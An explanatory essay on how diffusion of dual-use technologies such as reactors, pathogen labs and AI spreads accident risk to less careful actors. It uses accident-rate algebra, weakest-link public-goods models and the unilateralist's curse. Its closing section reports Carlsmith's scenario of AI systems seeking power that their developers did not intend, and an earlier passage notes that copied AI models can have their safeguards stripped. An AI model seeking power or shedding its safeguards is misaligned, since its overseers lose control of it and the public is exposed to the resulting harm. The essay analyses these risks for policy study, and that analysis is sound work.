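# Uneven safety standards and accident risk when dual-use technology spreads

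## What is the concern about uneven safety standards?

A dual-use technology has beneficial civilian uses but can also serve military ends or cause large-scale harm. Nuclear fission can power cities or warheads, the skills needed to study a dangerous virus overlap with those needed to make one, and a program that finds software flaws can help owners repair them or intruders exploit them. Such technologies seldom stay with their inventors. Their spread, called diffusion, happens through sale, copying, publication, theft or independent development. It brings them to states, companies and laboratories that differ in how much they care about safety, how strictly they are regulated and what they can afford. The concern is that the least careful of them will have accidents that harm other people.

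The best-known statement of this concern is *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report that Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy funded the report, which Danzig addressed to the American national security community. He claims that proliferation almost always follows soon after innovation, and that it puts great destructive power into the hands of others, whose safety priorities and standards are "likely to be less ambitious ..." than those of the United States.

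### Danzig's argument

Danzig's concern begins with the United States, which he expects to have accidents with technologies that are complex, opaque, new and in constant interaction. When CNAS launched the report, it stressed that such accidents happen even when people take considerable care. *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), a Breaking Defense article based on an interview with Danzig, gives examples. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery's computer misidentified a British jet as hostile, the operator did not override it in time, and the missile killed both crew members. The US Army ordered its Patriot batteries off automatic mode, but one unit turned it back on because of a misunderstood order, and a US Navy pilot died.

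Military superiority does little to prevent losses from accidents. Its main justification is that it strengthens deterrence, and Danzig argues that deterrence reduces attacks but not accidents. A threat of retaliation can dissuade someone who is deciding whether to attack, but it has no such effect on accidents because nobody chooses to have them.

Danzig's conclusion holds, but on narrower grounds than he gives. Fear of punishment can make people take precautions, which is how liability law is supposed to reduce accidents within a country. Between countries, a nuclear arsenal is a poor substitute for a court, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) point out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that countries have no legitimate authority above them that could put a common set of safety rules into effect.

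Danzig takes the history of the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft to suggest that the United States cannot count on keeping a monopoly on any technology it builds first. Those who acquire the technology later will probably be less careful, and the pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses and radiation that they release by accident could become "as much our problem as theirs". The pursuit of superiority is therefore likely to increase the risk of losing control, since each American advance eventually equips somebody else. When Jason Matheny was director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, his checklist for new programmes included the question of whether the United States would regret having developed the technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it.

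How closely diffusion follows innovation depends on the technology, so "almost invariably" is too strong. Danzig's premise fits software and biology better than nuclear technology. Breaking Defense itself notes that nine states have nuclear weapons, though many experts in the 1960s expected dozens. Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, compares nuclear, biological and information technology, and counts only 15 countries with plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. By contrast, government, university and company laboratories in many countries work on dangerous pathogens, and information technology is available wherever there is a computer. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, finds the same contrast within a single weapon, since building a swarm of autonomous drones may take the resources of a large actor, while the software that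 steers it spreads easily by copying.

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

An accident is unintended harm from developing or operating a technology, while misuse is intended harm. Biologists use the term biosafety for protection against accidental exposure and release, and biosecurity for protection against theft and deliberate release. These definitions come from *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

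Most international rules on dual-use technology deal with misuse. Harris's survey of them consists largely of treaties, export controls and anti-terrorism laws meant to keep weapons away from states and terrorists. Nuclear safety also has extensive rules, but Harris describes them as entirely distinct from the measures against proliferation. A country can therefore comply fully with non-proliferation rules and still run its reactors unsafely.

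Negligence blurs the line between accident and misuse. A company that skips a test to save a month chooses the risk of an explosion but does not intend one. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant placed negligent but unintended events somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed there that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage suits this subject better. If intention alone separates misuse from accident, then harm caused by carelessness, which is what Danzig worries about, counts as an accident even when someone is to blame.

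Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead object that both terms direct attention to the last link in a causal chain. Their example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

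Zwetsloot and Dafoe call causes of this kind structural because they lie in the incentives and competition around an actor, so the risk would stay much the same if a more cautious engineer took over the job. Structural risk in their sense doesn't require an accident. On one prominent reading of 1914, the European railways worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation that helped bring on the war. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, since "structural" refers to where a harm comes from and "accident" to whether anyone intended it.

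### More actors and less careful actors

Diffusion can raise the number of accidents in two ways, which arguments about it often conflate. First, more actors usually means more activity, which means more accidents even if every newcomer is as careful as the pioneer. Second, newcomers may have more accidents for the same amount of activity.

A little algebra keeps the two apart. Exposure is the amount of hazardous activity an actor carries out, counted in flights, reactor-years, experiments or training runs, and the accident rate is accidents divided by exposure. Let the leader, the actor with the most advanced version of the technology, have exposure E_L and accident rate r_L, and let the followers together have exposure E_F and rate r_F. The expected number of accidents is then

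E_L·r_L + E_F·r_F = E_L·r_L + E_F·r_L + E_F·(r_F − r_L)

On the right, E_L·r_L is the number of accidents the leader would have had alone, E_F·r_L is the effect of more activity at the leader's level of care, and E_F·(r_F − r_L) is the effect of lower care. Suppose that 100 laboratories have one accident a year between them, and that diffusion adds another 100 with three times the accident rate. The total rises from one accident a year to four. Of the three extra accidents, one comes from the increase in the number of laboratories and two from the newcomers' lower level of care, so bringing the newcomers up to the leader's standard would prevent two. If they were already as careful as the leader, this policy would prevent no accidents, and the total would still have doubled.

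GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) drew the same distinction between inexperience and low standards within a single country. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government paid for many new laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, for the most dangerous pathogens. The number at level 4 went from 5 to 15, including at least one still in planning. Experts told GAO that any such laboratory carries a baseline risk from human error, so expansion raises the total risk, and that the risks are greater at new laboratories with less experience. Neither effect depends on laxer rules abroad. A new operator can work to the same standard as an old one and still have more accidents until it gains experience, so a high accident rate among followers does not by itself prove low standards.

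The algebra is also incomplete because it treats each actor's accidents as separate. An earlier CNAS essay on the future of war (2015) explains diffusion with the example of the car. One car gets a person somewhere faster, but a world full of cars has gridlock and smog. Danzig also considers the growing number and complexity of interactions, and argues that other people's lower standards amplify the risk. The number of pairs of armed states that can misread each other grows faster than the number of states. Two states make one pair and nine make 36, though not every pair has a dispute.

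### What "less careful" means

A safety standard is the level of precaution that an actor has to meet or sets for itself. Standards differ in ambition and funding, which Danzig mentions, and also in regulation.

Actors differ in their priorities, above all in how they settle what Trager calls the trade-off between safety and performance, since effort spent making a system safer can't go into making it more capable or ready sooner. Trager sees this trade-off across emerging technologies, often where fast development and deployment are especially valued. Actors also differ in how strictly they are regulated, through licences, inspections and penalties, and in how much money and how many skilled people they have. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Flagging Down a Runaway Technology*, Evan, one of two scholars of technological disaster, described the worry about diffusion entirely in terms of money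 and skilled people, expecting technology to spread to poor countries without the engineers, scientists and executives to keep up with it.

These differences do not always occur together. The Uber engineers had a working emergency brake and turned it off, which was a failure of priorities more than of means. A poor state may have strict laws but too few inspectors to enforce them, and a rich state may have the means to be careful but rush anyway.

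What an actor's rules require can also differ from what its staff do, and the rules are far easier to observe. GAO's 2026 report compared the published biosafety and biosecurity documents of ten members of the G20 group of major economies with ten components of American guidance. How closely they matched varied widely. For high-risk agents such as Ebola virus, the documents of Australia, Canada and China had language comparable to most of the extra precautions in the American guidance. This result gives little support to the view that Chinese rules are plainly laxer on paper. But GAO did not evaluate how far any country implements or enforces its documents, so the comparison does not show what laboratory staff do in practice. The American manual used as the basis for comparison is itself advisory.

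### Accidents that cross borders

Danzig's concern about uneven safety standards depends on accidents whose effects cross borders. An airliner that crashes on a domestic flight mostly harms the people of the country whose standards failed. If every accident were like that, uneven standards would be a domestic problem, and he would have no case to make to the Pentagon.

A pathogen that spreads easily from person to person can escape a laboratory and infect people who have never heard of the place, but an infection that doesn't spread between people stays with the worker who caught it, however poor the laboratory. Radiation travels on wind and water, as it did from the Chernobyl reactor in 1986. Nothing naturally stops self-copying software at a border, so Danzig recommends built-in off switches like the one in Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges. Its makers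 had set it to shut down after a certain time.

The remaining risk comes from how other governments react. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, counts both decisions based on false or misread information and breakdowns of command and control as inadvertent or mistaken nuclear escalation. Breaking Defense offers a scenario of the same type, in which a defensive AI system wrongly blames Russia for a North Korean cyberattack on the American power grid, and a human who is still formally in charge retaliates against Russia. In that case, one state's poor testing harms another state that may have done everything right.

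### Why accident counts mislead

Danzig argues that other people's safety standards are "likely" to be lower and that nobody can reliably estimate the resulting risks. The mishaps that Breaking Defense sets beside his argument are mostly American. They support his view that careful actors have accidents, but they don't show whether less careful followers have more. The obvious way to find out is to count known accidents by country, but such counts are unreliable.

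One problem with comparing countries by their number of accidents is that the count doesn't account for exposure, or how much each country uses the technology. A country with ten accidents in 1,000 reactor-years looks worse than a country with two in 50, yet the second has four times the accident rate. Often nobody knows the exposure. GAO found in 2007 that no federal agency could say how many high-containment laboratories the United States had, and GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, a testimony from about ten years later, repeated the finding. Without that number, nobody can calculate an accident rate for American laboratories or compare it with another country's.

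Some accidents also go unreported. One of the incidents behind GAO's 2007 testimony was Texas A&M University's failure to tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that staff had been in contact with dangerous agents, and GAO noted confusion over what counted as contact. This happened even though the United States has a free press and a legislature that holds public hearings on laboratory safety. The unreported share is probably larger in countries where journalists cannot publish and officials suffer for passing on bad news. Uneven reporting also distorts comparisons between institutions, since a laboratory that records every torn glove will look more dangerous than one that records only hospital admissions.

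An open society that leads in a technology tends to have more recorded accidents, because it does more of the hazardous activity and reports more of what goes wrong. A long list of American accidents is therefore what we would expect even if Danzig were right about other countries. The list doesn't support him either, because a closed country that reports no accidents may have hidden them or had none. Comparisons are more reliable when an outside body counts both the accidents and the activity, or when an accident is too large for any government to hide.

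## Why do safety standards differ between states and between developers?

Most explanations of why safety standards differ fit into a single calculation. Suppose that a company is deciding whether to adopt a precaution, such as an extra month of testing. It gains by doing so if

λ·H·Δp > k + v·d

On the left, H is the harm an accident would cause, λ is the share of that harm the company expects to bear itself, and Δp is how much it believes the precaution would lower the probability of an accident. On the right, k is the cost in money and staff, d is the delay in months, and v is what each month is worth to the company.

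Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm, and testing would cut its probability by one percentage point, at a cost of $3 million plus a month's delay worth $2 million. The testing prevents $10 million of expected harm for $5 million, so a company that would have to pay for all the damage will do it. A company that would pay for only 30 per cent of the damage will skip the test, because the test would save it only $3 million in expected payments. A company in a close race will also skip it if a month's delay would cost $8 million instead of $2 million. So will a company that never heard about earlier accidents and thinks the test would lower the probability by only 0.2 percentage points.

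A regulator can get more companies to run safety tests by fining those that skip them or refusing them a licence. Poverty can also keep standards low, because a poor operator may know that a precaution is worth its cost and still lack the money or engineers for it.

### Money, staff and regulators

Aviation offers unusually good evidence on how a country's government affects its safety oversight. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national regulators and scores how fully they carry out their oversight duties. *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) compares these scores with two World Bank governance indicators. Government effectiveness covers the quality of the civil service, its independence from political pressure, and how well the government makes and carries out policy. Regulatory quality covers a government's ability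 to write and apply sound rules.

Nobody can observe either quality directly, so the researchers treated both as hidden variables that show up in several measurements. They used confirmatory factor analysis to check that the measurements move together as they would if one underlying quality drove them. A structural equation model then estimated how well each quality predicts the audit score. Leaving out the measurement part, the model has the form

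audit score = a + b₁·(government effectiveness) + b₂·(regulatory quality) + error

where b₁ is the expected difference in score between two states that differ by one unit in government effectiveness but have the same regulatory quality. States with better governance had better oversight, and the link was clearest for government effectiveness. This fits the view that a regulator needs competent staff and protection from political pressure more than it needs well-written rules. But rich countries tend to have both effective governments and well-staffed aviation authorities, so the association doesn't reveal how much a poor country would gain from reforming its civil service without also spending more.

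According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the airline industry's 2017 safety report listed weak state oversight among the most common contributing factors in accidents over the previous five years. Regulators are only part of why companies differ. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker studied airlines in seventy countries from 1990 to 2016 and found more accidents at those whose directors were less qualified or sat on too many other boards.

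Miller and Sagan (2009), in *Nuclear power without nuclear proliferation?*, compared the governments of 30 states that had nuclear power plants with those of some 50 others that had asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for help in exploring the option. The aspiring states were less democratic and had significantly lower average scores on the World Bank's measures of control of corruption, political stability, government effectiveness and regulatory quality.

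Miller and Sagan compare governments and infer the safety problem from that comparison. Much of their concern is also about misuse. To show what corruption can do, they cite the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which deliberately sold nuclear technology. They call their figures a worst case because many of the aspiring states would not manage to build a reactor soon.

*Ready for nuclear energy?* (Jewell 2011) supports that caveat. It compared 52 would-be newcomers with the established nuclear countries, which are typically larger, richer and more stable, with more effective governments. Ten newcomers closely resembled the established group, and Jewell judged these the most likely to build. In another ten, political instability made the outcome uncertain. Fourteen had lower capacities and would need especially strong international help, and the remaining 18 were less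 likely to build at all. The average aspirant is therefore a poor guide to the average new operator, since the countries least able to run a reactor are also the least able to buy one. *New Nuclear Energy* (Squassoni 2024) counted 31 countries with nuclear power plants, plus Taiwan, which is barely more than Miller and Sagan's 30, although the total also reflects countries such as Germany giving up nuclear power.

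This filter depends on reactors being expensive and too large for small electricity grids. Vendors of small modular reactors, which produce up to 300 megawatts and are partly assembled in factories, promise to remove both obstacles. Squassoni expects some of the new plants to go to countries with fragile governance and little experience. If she is right, cheaper reactors will weaken this unintended safeguard.

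### Secrecy, liability and public pressure

The best-known argument that secrecy lowers safety standards appears in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of CNAS. They claim that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China. Disasters in the United States, they observe, tend to lead to new rules, as when Ohio legislators took up rail safety after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed there in 2023. In China the state keeps many accidents out of the news and falsifies death tolls. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage.

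Drexel and Kelley argue that when people don't hear about accidents, they can't demand reform, business owners escape blame, and the public comes to see new technology as nearly free of risk. They call this "disaster amnesia". As evidence they cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly 80 per cent of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. They add that China is rushing to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that officials who fear for their careers hide problems from their superiors.

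The survey is weak support because, as Drexel and Kelley note, people whose lives improved greatly during decades of rapid technological change have another reason to be optimistic. Some of their cases also fit the theory badly. The poisoned infant formula of 2008 and the Wenzhou collision caused public outcry, so people did learn of them. The complaint in these cases is that the reforms afterwards achieved little.

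Drexel and Kelley have stronger evidence that officials conceal disasters. In the 1990s, local authorities in China suppressed reports that people were catching HIV by selling blood or receiving transfusions, and at least a million became infected. In 2002, the Chinese government covered up the SARS outbreak for about four months. These cases show how secrecy makes a disaster larger once it has begun. Secrecy could also make accidents more frequent if it keeps engineers and regulators uninformed as well as the public, but Drexel and Kelley offer less evidence of that.

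Chinese writers have also raised concerns about the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reported that people in Chinese AI had significantly changed how they viewed and discussed safety over the previous two years. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, found Chinese defence experts worried that AI would make military crises harder for Beijing to control. In June 2026 the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published an essay in which a scholar at a state think tank called for standard safety reports from leading AI companies, outside evaluation and spot checks by regulators. He asked how the world could avoid a "Chernobyl moment" in AI, citing the same disaster that Drexel and Kelley open with. Chinese experts can evidently learn from foreign disasters even where censors hide domestic ones.

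Other Chinese replies question the motive for such warnings. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, describes talk of AI risk as a tool that governments and companies use to compete. The Global Times essay warns that safety rules written without other countries would become a new technology barrier. Drexel and Kelley do recommend restricting the flow of AI research to China, which is a reason to check their evidence, but a warning that serves someone's interests can still be true.

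In Joe Webster's 2023 *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley questioned whether Beijing's support for international standards was sincere, and Drexel doubted that China's safety writers had much influence. Kelley also predicted that China would not soon move from technological optimism to American-style wariness, because its media drew no lessons from failures. The shift that Carnegie reported is evidence against her prediction among experts. It is much weaker evidence of how Chinese developers behave, which essays and published discussion can't settle.

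Democracies also keep safety information secret. During the Cold War, the US Air Force stopped reporting all of its nuclear weapons accidents to the engineers at Sandia National Laboratories responsible for the weapons' safety. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds that the risk of an accidental detonation is hard to assess because nuclear-armed states are not open about their safety records. Military programmes everywhere avoid much of the scrutiny that civilian airlines get, so safety standards can differ more between two programmes in one country than between two countries.

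Liability has similar exceptions. Many democracies, including the United States, cap what the operator of a nuclear plant must pay after an accident, which lowers λ even in countries with strong courts. λ is usually lower still for harm abroad, because foreign victims can't vote in the operator's country and often have trouble suing there.

### The value of getting ahead

Drexel and Kelley also claim that ambitious challengers usually accept more risk than established powers. One of their examples is China's rush into the commercial satellite business in the 1990s. In 1996, a rocket hit a Chinese town and killed an unknown number of people. But v in the calculation above isn't necessarily larger for whoever is behind. A leader that expects to profit from staying ahead may value a month more than a follower with no chance of catching up. Competitive pressure also affected safety at Uber, a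 well-funded American company.

It is also unclear how far American and Chinese developers are pursuing the same goal. On the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says their competition is hard to call a race. In his view, the United States gives priority to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can, while China concentrates on efficient systems and wide practical use. If Chan is right, American developers are under more pressure to release the most capable model early. Wide use has its own dangers, but mostly because it exposes more people to the technology's failures.

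### Is the low opinion of other countries a prejudice?

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson thinks that Western judgments about who can handle dangerous technology rest on prejudice. *Orientalism and the Arms Race* (Gusterson, 1991) examines how Westerners talk about Third World countries that want nuclear weapons. In a 2017 talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he used the term "nuclear orientalism" for the portrayal of countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America as too immature for weapons that Western states may keep. He cites Kenneth Adelman, a Reagan administration official, who saw the real danger in "some miserable Third World country" using the bomb out of desperation. He also cites an arms control expert who expected public opinion to restrain democracies from acquiring nuclear weapons, and replies that Britain, France and the United States all decided to build the bomb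 without public debate.

Nearly all of his examples concern misuse, meaning whether a government would start a nuclear war on purpose. A state with a rational leader can still maintain its warheads badly, and a prejudiced speaker's claim can still be true. But his complaint does support a reasonable demand that anyone who calls other countries careless about accidents should produce evidence and apply the same test to their own country.

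Danzig does badly on this test because he says other countries' standards are likely to be lower without comparing them. Drexel and Kelley do somewhat better because they describe a mechanism and give cases, but they list China's failures without comparing how often China and other countries fail.

Miller and Sagan applied the same measures to both groups of states, as Gusterson's objection requires. But the World Bank's indicators draw partly on the opinions of experts and business people, who could share the prejudice. The aviation study reduces that doubt. ICAO's auditors check regulators against specific requirements, and the scores they give still rise with government effectiveness, which prejudice could explain only if the auditors also shared it.

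Gusterson makes a stronger case against the assumption that Western nuclear powers are careful. The United States had plenty of money and excellent engineers, yet it kept weapons that failed to meet safety standards set in 1968 on quick-reaction alert until 1990.

### What latecomers can import

Newcomers' inexperience should make them more dangerous, but they don't have to repeat everything the pioneers went through. Economists have long described a similar advantage for countries that industrialise late, which can buy machines that others spent decades improving.

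In *Outline of a Code of Conduct*, Thompson (2011) expected that countries unable to design or manufacture the main parts of a nuclear power plant would import Generation III reactors, later versions of designs that established nuclear countries have used for decades. These countries can also adopt international safety rules and learn from accidents elsewhere. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which shares operating experience among its members. A latecomer may therefore have a lower accident rate than the pioneers had at the same stage, even if its rate is higher than theirs is now.

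Some of the pioneers' knowledge is harder to buy. Squassoni notes that most countries began with small prototypes and built larger reactors as they gained expertise. The reactors that the United States began building between 1954 and 1963 ranged from 6.5 to 257 megawatts, and those of the following decade from 436 to 1,257. A country whose first reactor is a large imported one avoids the mistakes of the early designs, but its operators and inspectors miss the years of practice on smaller machines. Adopting foreign rules does not teach inspectors to recognize when an operator is breaking them. The rules may also be optional, as with the IAEA's code of conduct for research reactors, which states decide for themselves how far to follow.

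The advantage also depends on buying a mature design. Squassoni counts at least 83 designs for small modular reactors, very few of which are operating. A country that buys one of the first reactors of a given design will discover its faults itself, perhaps with a less experienced regulator than the vendor has at home.

Safety features are also easier to remove from some technologies than from others. Drexel and Kelley point out that someone who copies an AI model can alter it and remove its safeguards. The buyer of a reactor would find it much harder to leave out the containment building.

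## When does the least careful actor determine the total risk?

How much of the danger comes from the least careful actor depends on how careless it is, how much it does and how many others there are. Let h_i be actor i's accident rate, here the probability that one operation ends in an accident, and n_i its exposure, the number of operations it carries out in a year. If accidents happen independently of one another, the actor gets through one operation safely with probability 1 − h_i, and through all of them with probability (1 − h_i)^(n_i). Multiplying these figures for all actors gives the probability of a year without any accident, so the probability of at least one is

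P = 1 − Π(1 − h_i)^(n_i)

where Π stands for the product over all actors. When the total is small, P is close to the sum of the terms n_i·h_i. This sum is the expected number of accidents, and each term is one actor's share of it. The largest term matters most, whoever it belongs to.

### Two examples

Suppose that nine laboratories each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, and a tenth laboratory has a 2 per cent chance. The probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999^9 × 0.98, or about 2.9 per cent. If the nine careful laboratories halve their risk, the total falls to about 2.4 per cent. If the careless one halves its risk instead, the total falls to about 1.9 per cent, which is more than twice the reduction. This result depends on the number of careful laboratories, since twenty of them would together contribute about as much risk as the careless one.

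Suppose a leader carries out 200 operations a year, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of an accident. A follower carries out only 10, but each is ten times as likely to cause an accident. The leader's chance of an accident over the year is about 2 per cent and the follower's about 1 per cent. Halving the leader's accident rate would cut the combined risk from about 3 per cent to 2, while halving the follower's would cut it only to 2.5. The follower would become the larger source of risk if it carried out more than 20 operations a year.

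Danzig could therefore be right that followers have lower standards and still be wrong to expect most accidents from them. A follower that is ten times as careless as the leader contributes more accidents only if the leader is less than ten times as active. The sum also weights every accident equally, but the leader's accidents deserve extra weight if a more advanced version of the technology can do more damage.

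Over longer periods, even careful actors pose a serious risk. If accident rates stayed constant for a century, the ten laboratories would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one accident. Closing the careless laboratory at the start would still leave a 59 per cent chance.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists study a similar question about public goods, which everyone can enjoy without leaving less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) expect companies and states to spend too little on safety because they can free ride, or benefit from what others spend. How much an actor can free ride depends on how individual contributions combine.

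In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for combining individual contributions into a total. Under the summation rule, the total is the sum of all contributions. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when one laboratory's vaccine serves the whole world. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts. Brooks retells Hirshleifer's main example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant of a low-lying island builds a dyke along part of the coast. Once the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so extra height elsewhere is wasted.

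Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's effort. Person i gains v_i if the system works and has a cost of c_i per unit of effort. When people choose their effort separately, the person with the highest benefit-cost ratio, v_i/c_i, determines reliability under the summation and best-shot rules, and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio determines reliability.

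The way individual efforts combine can greatly affect the probability of failure. Suppose this probability is e^(−x), where x is the combined effort under whichever rule applies. Someone working alone would add effort until the probability fell to c_i/v_i, the cost of a unit of effort divided by the value of avoiding failure. Suppose this ratio is 1 per cent for a careful person and 20 per cent for a careless one. Under summation or best shot, the careful person provides all the effort and the system fails 1 per cent of the time. Under the weakest-link rule, it fails at least 20 per cent of the time because the careful person gains nothing by exceeding the other's effort.

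Twenty per cent is the best of several possible outcomes in that case, because two people who both make less effort also have no reason to change on their own. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the best one, but Cornes and Hartley (2007) note in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* that experiments have not supported this.

An actor can gain by free riding under the summation or best-shot rule, but one that shirks under the weakest-link rule reduces its own protection too. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a few powerful states might find it worthwhile to provide AI safety whatever others do. That could work for safety research, where one good result can serve everyone, but not for a precaution that every developer has to take itself, unless the powerful states pay the others to take it.

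### Accidents usually follow a weaker rule

Independent accidents do not follow the weakest-link rule, since in the first example better care at the nine careful laboratories still reduced the total risk. They follow a rule somewhere between the sum and the minimum. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his earlier paper, described such intermediate cases by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smaller ones more weight. Cornes and Hartley use a more flexible formula:

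G = (Σ β_i·g_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

G is the total amount of the public good, g_i is what actor i contributes and β_i is the weight of that contribution. When ρ = 1 and every weight is one, the formula gives the ordinary sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smallest contribution. Cornes and Hartley call goods between these two cases "weaker-link" goods, where an improvement by a low contributor raises the total much more than the same improvement by a high one.

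Independent accidents fit this formula with ρ = −1. Let g_i = 1/h_i, the average number of operations between actor i's accidents, and let β_i = n_i, the actor's number of operations per year. Then G = 1/Σ(n_i·h_i), the average number of years between accidents anywhere.

If we count a year's work at each of the ten laboratories as one operation, the careless laboratory has an accident every 50 years on average, and each careful one has an accident every 1,000 years. The group as a whole has one about every 34 years. Doubling the interval at all nine careful laboratories would lengthen the group's interval to 41 years, while doubling it at only the careless one would lengthen it to 53. If the nine never had accidents, the group would still have one every 50 years. The least careful actor therefore limits how safe the world can be, and the other actors' accident rates determine how far it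 falls short of that limit.

### When the weakest-link rule does apply

Accident risk strictly follows the weakest-link rule only when a single failure is enough to harm everyone, as the escape of a highly contagious pathogen could be.

Another condition is that nobody can protect themselves separately. Brooks points out that Hirshleifer's island example fails this condition, because a nervous inhabitant could build a dyke around his own land. If two people each own half of a square island, the nervous one's dyke would need to be 50% longer. It would cost more, but his neighbour's carelessness would no longer flood him. Governments can similarly protect their countries by closing borders, stockpiling vaccines or disconnecting computer networks, but these measures are less useful when the harm spreads before anyone notices it.

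The strict rule requires more than a single failure that harms everyone, because careful actors can have that failure too. On the island, every dyke faces the same sea at the same time. A flood high enough to cross a high dyke also crosses the low one, so raising the high dyke prevents no floods. Accidents with separate causes are different, because a glove can tear in a careful laboratory regardless of how well the others are run. The table applies both assumptions to the ten laboratories.

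| | Separate causes | One common test |
|---|---|---|
| Present standards | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Nine careful laboratories halve their risk | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| The careless laboratory halves its risk | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The weakest-link rule is also a good approximation when one actor's risk is far larger than everyone else's combined. If the nine careful laboratories each had a 0.001 per cent chance of an accident, the total would be 2.01 per cent, and further improvements at those nine would barely reduce it.

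Adding actors also affects risk differently under the two assumptions. Varian finds that under the weakest-link rule, adding identical people leaves reliability unchanged, just as another dyke of the same height doesn't change the lowest point. Adding people who differ in how burdensome they find effort tends to make the system less reliable, because a larger group is likely to include someone who finds it more burdensome. When accidents have separate causes, even identical newcomers raise the total risk. The weakest-link rule therefore implies that diffusion adds no risk as long as every newcomer meets the leader's standard. This implication holds for dykes but not for most laboratories or reactors.

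### The risk from honest mistakes

An actor can cause the accident without being habitually careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors, each able to take a step that affects everyone, such as releasing a genetically altered organism. They all want the common good, but each makes its own imperfect estimate of whether the step would be beneficial. If the step is in fact harmful and each actor has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one of N actors goes ahead is

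P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This has the same form as the accident formula, with mistaken judgements in place of accidents. Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and the actors' errors in estimating it are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One actor would go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four actors and 82 per cent with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. The most optimistic actor decides the outcome, and this may be a different actor each time, so an inspector looking for consistently low standards would not identify that actor in advance.

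Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example of this kind of accident. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia before Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how much more cautious each actor should become as the number of actors grows. They assume that the true values of possible steps and the errors in actors' estimates both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. A level of caution that was right for the inventor is therefore too low once three others have the technology, even if all three are just as cautious. Similarly, the accident formula implies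 that ten equally active actors must each have a tenth of the original accident rate to keep the total the same as with one.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should defer more to the group, for instance by majority vote. They admit that history gives uncertain support for this, because dissidents acting alone started much of what people now regard as progress. But they suggest that successful dissidents may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have deferred too much for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, uses their admission about history to argue against them.

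The objection is stronger against a general rule of deference than against caution with dangerous technology. A good average record for people who acted alone is weak evidence about steps whose failures would be large and irreversible. A different weakness of the model is that it assumes the actors' errors are independent. Scientists who read the same papers often make the same mistake, and if all their errors were identical, ten actors would be no more likely than one to go ahead.

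### Does care increase with resources?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies the argument about numbers to future AI systems that might seek power in ways their developers did not intend. Once some developers can build such systems, he expects that a growing number will be able to, and that they will have different beliefs, values and incentives. If safety requires substantial caution, some developers probably won't be careful enough, even if many are. The less careful ones may be overconfident, care more about profit, or work where regulation and liability are weak.

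The total risk also depends on whether the careless developers have the most powerful systems. Carlsmith suggests that developers who spend less on safety might improve their systems faster, in which case the least careful developers would have the most powerful ones. But he also notes that social responsibility is correlated with access to resources and talent, so the most capable developers would tend to be among the more careful.

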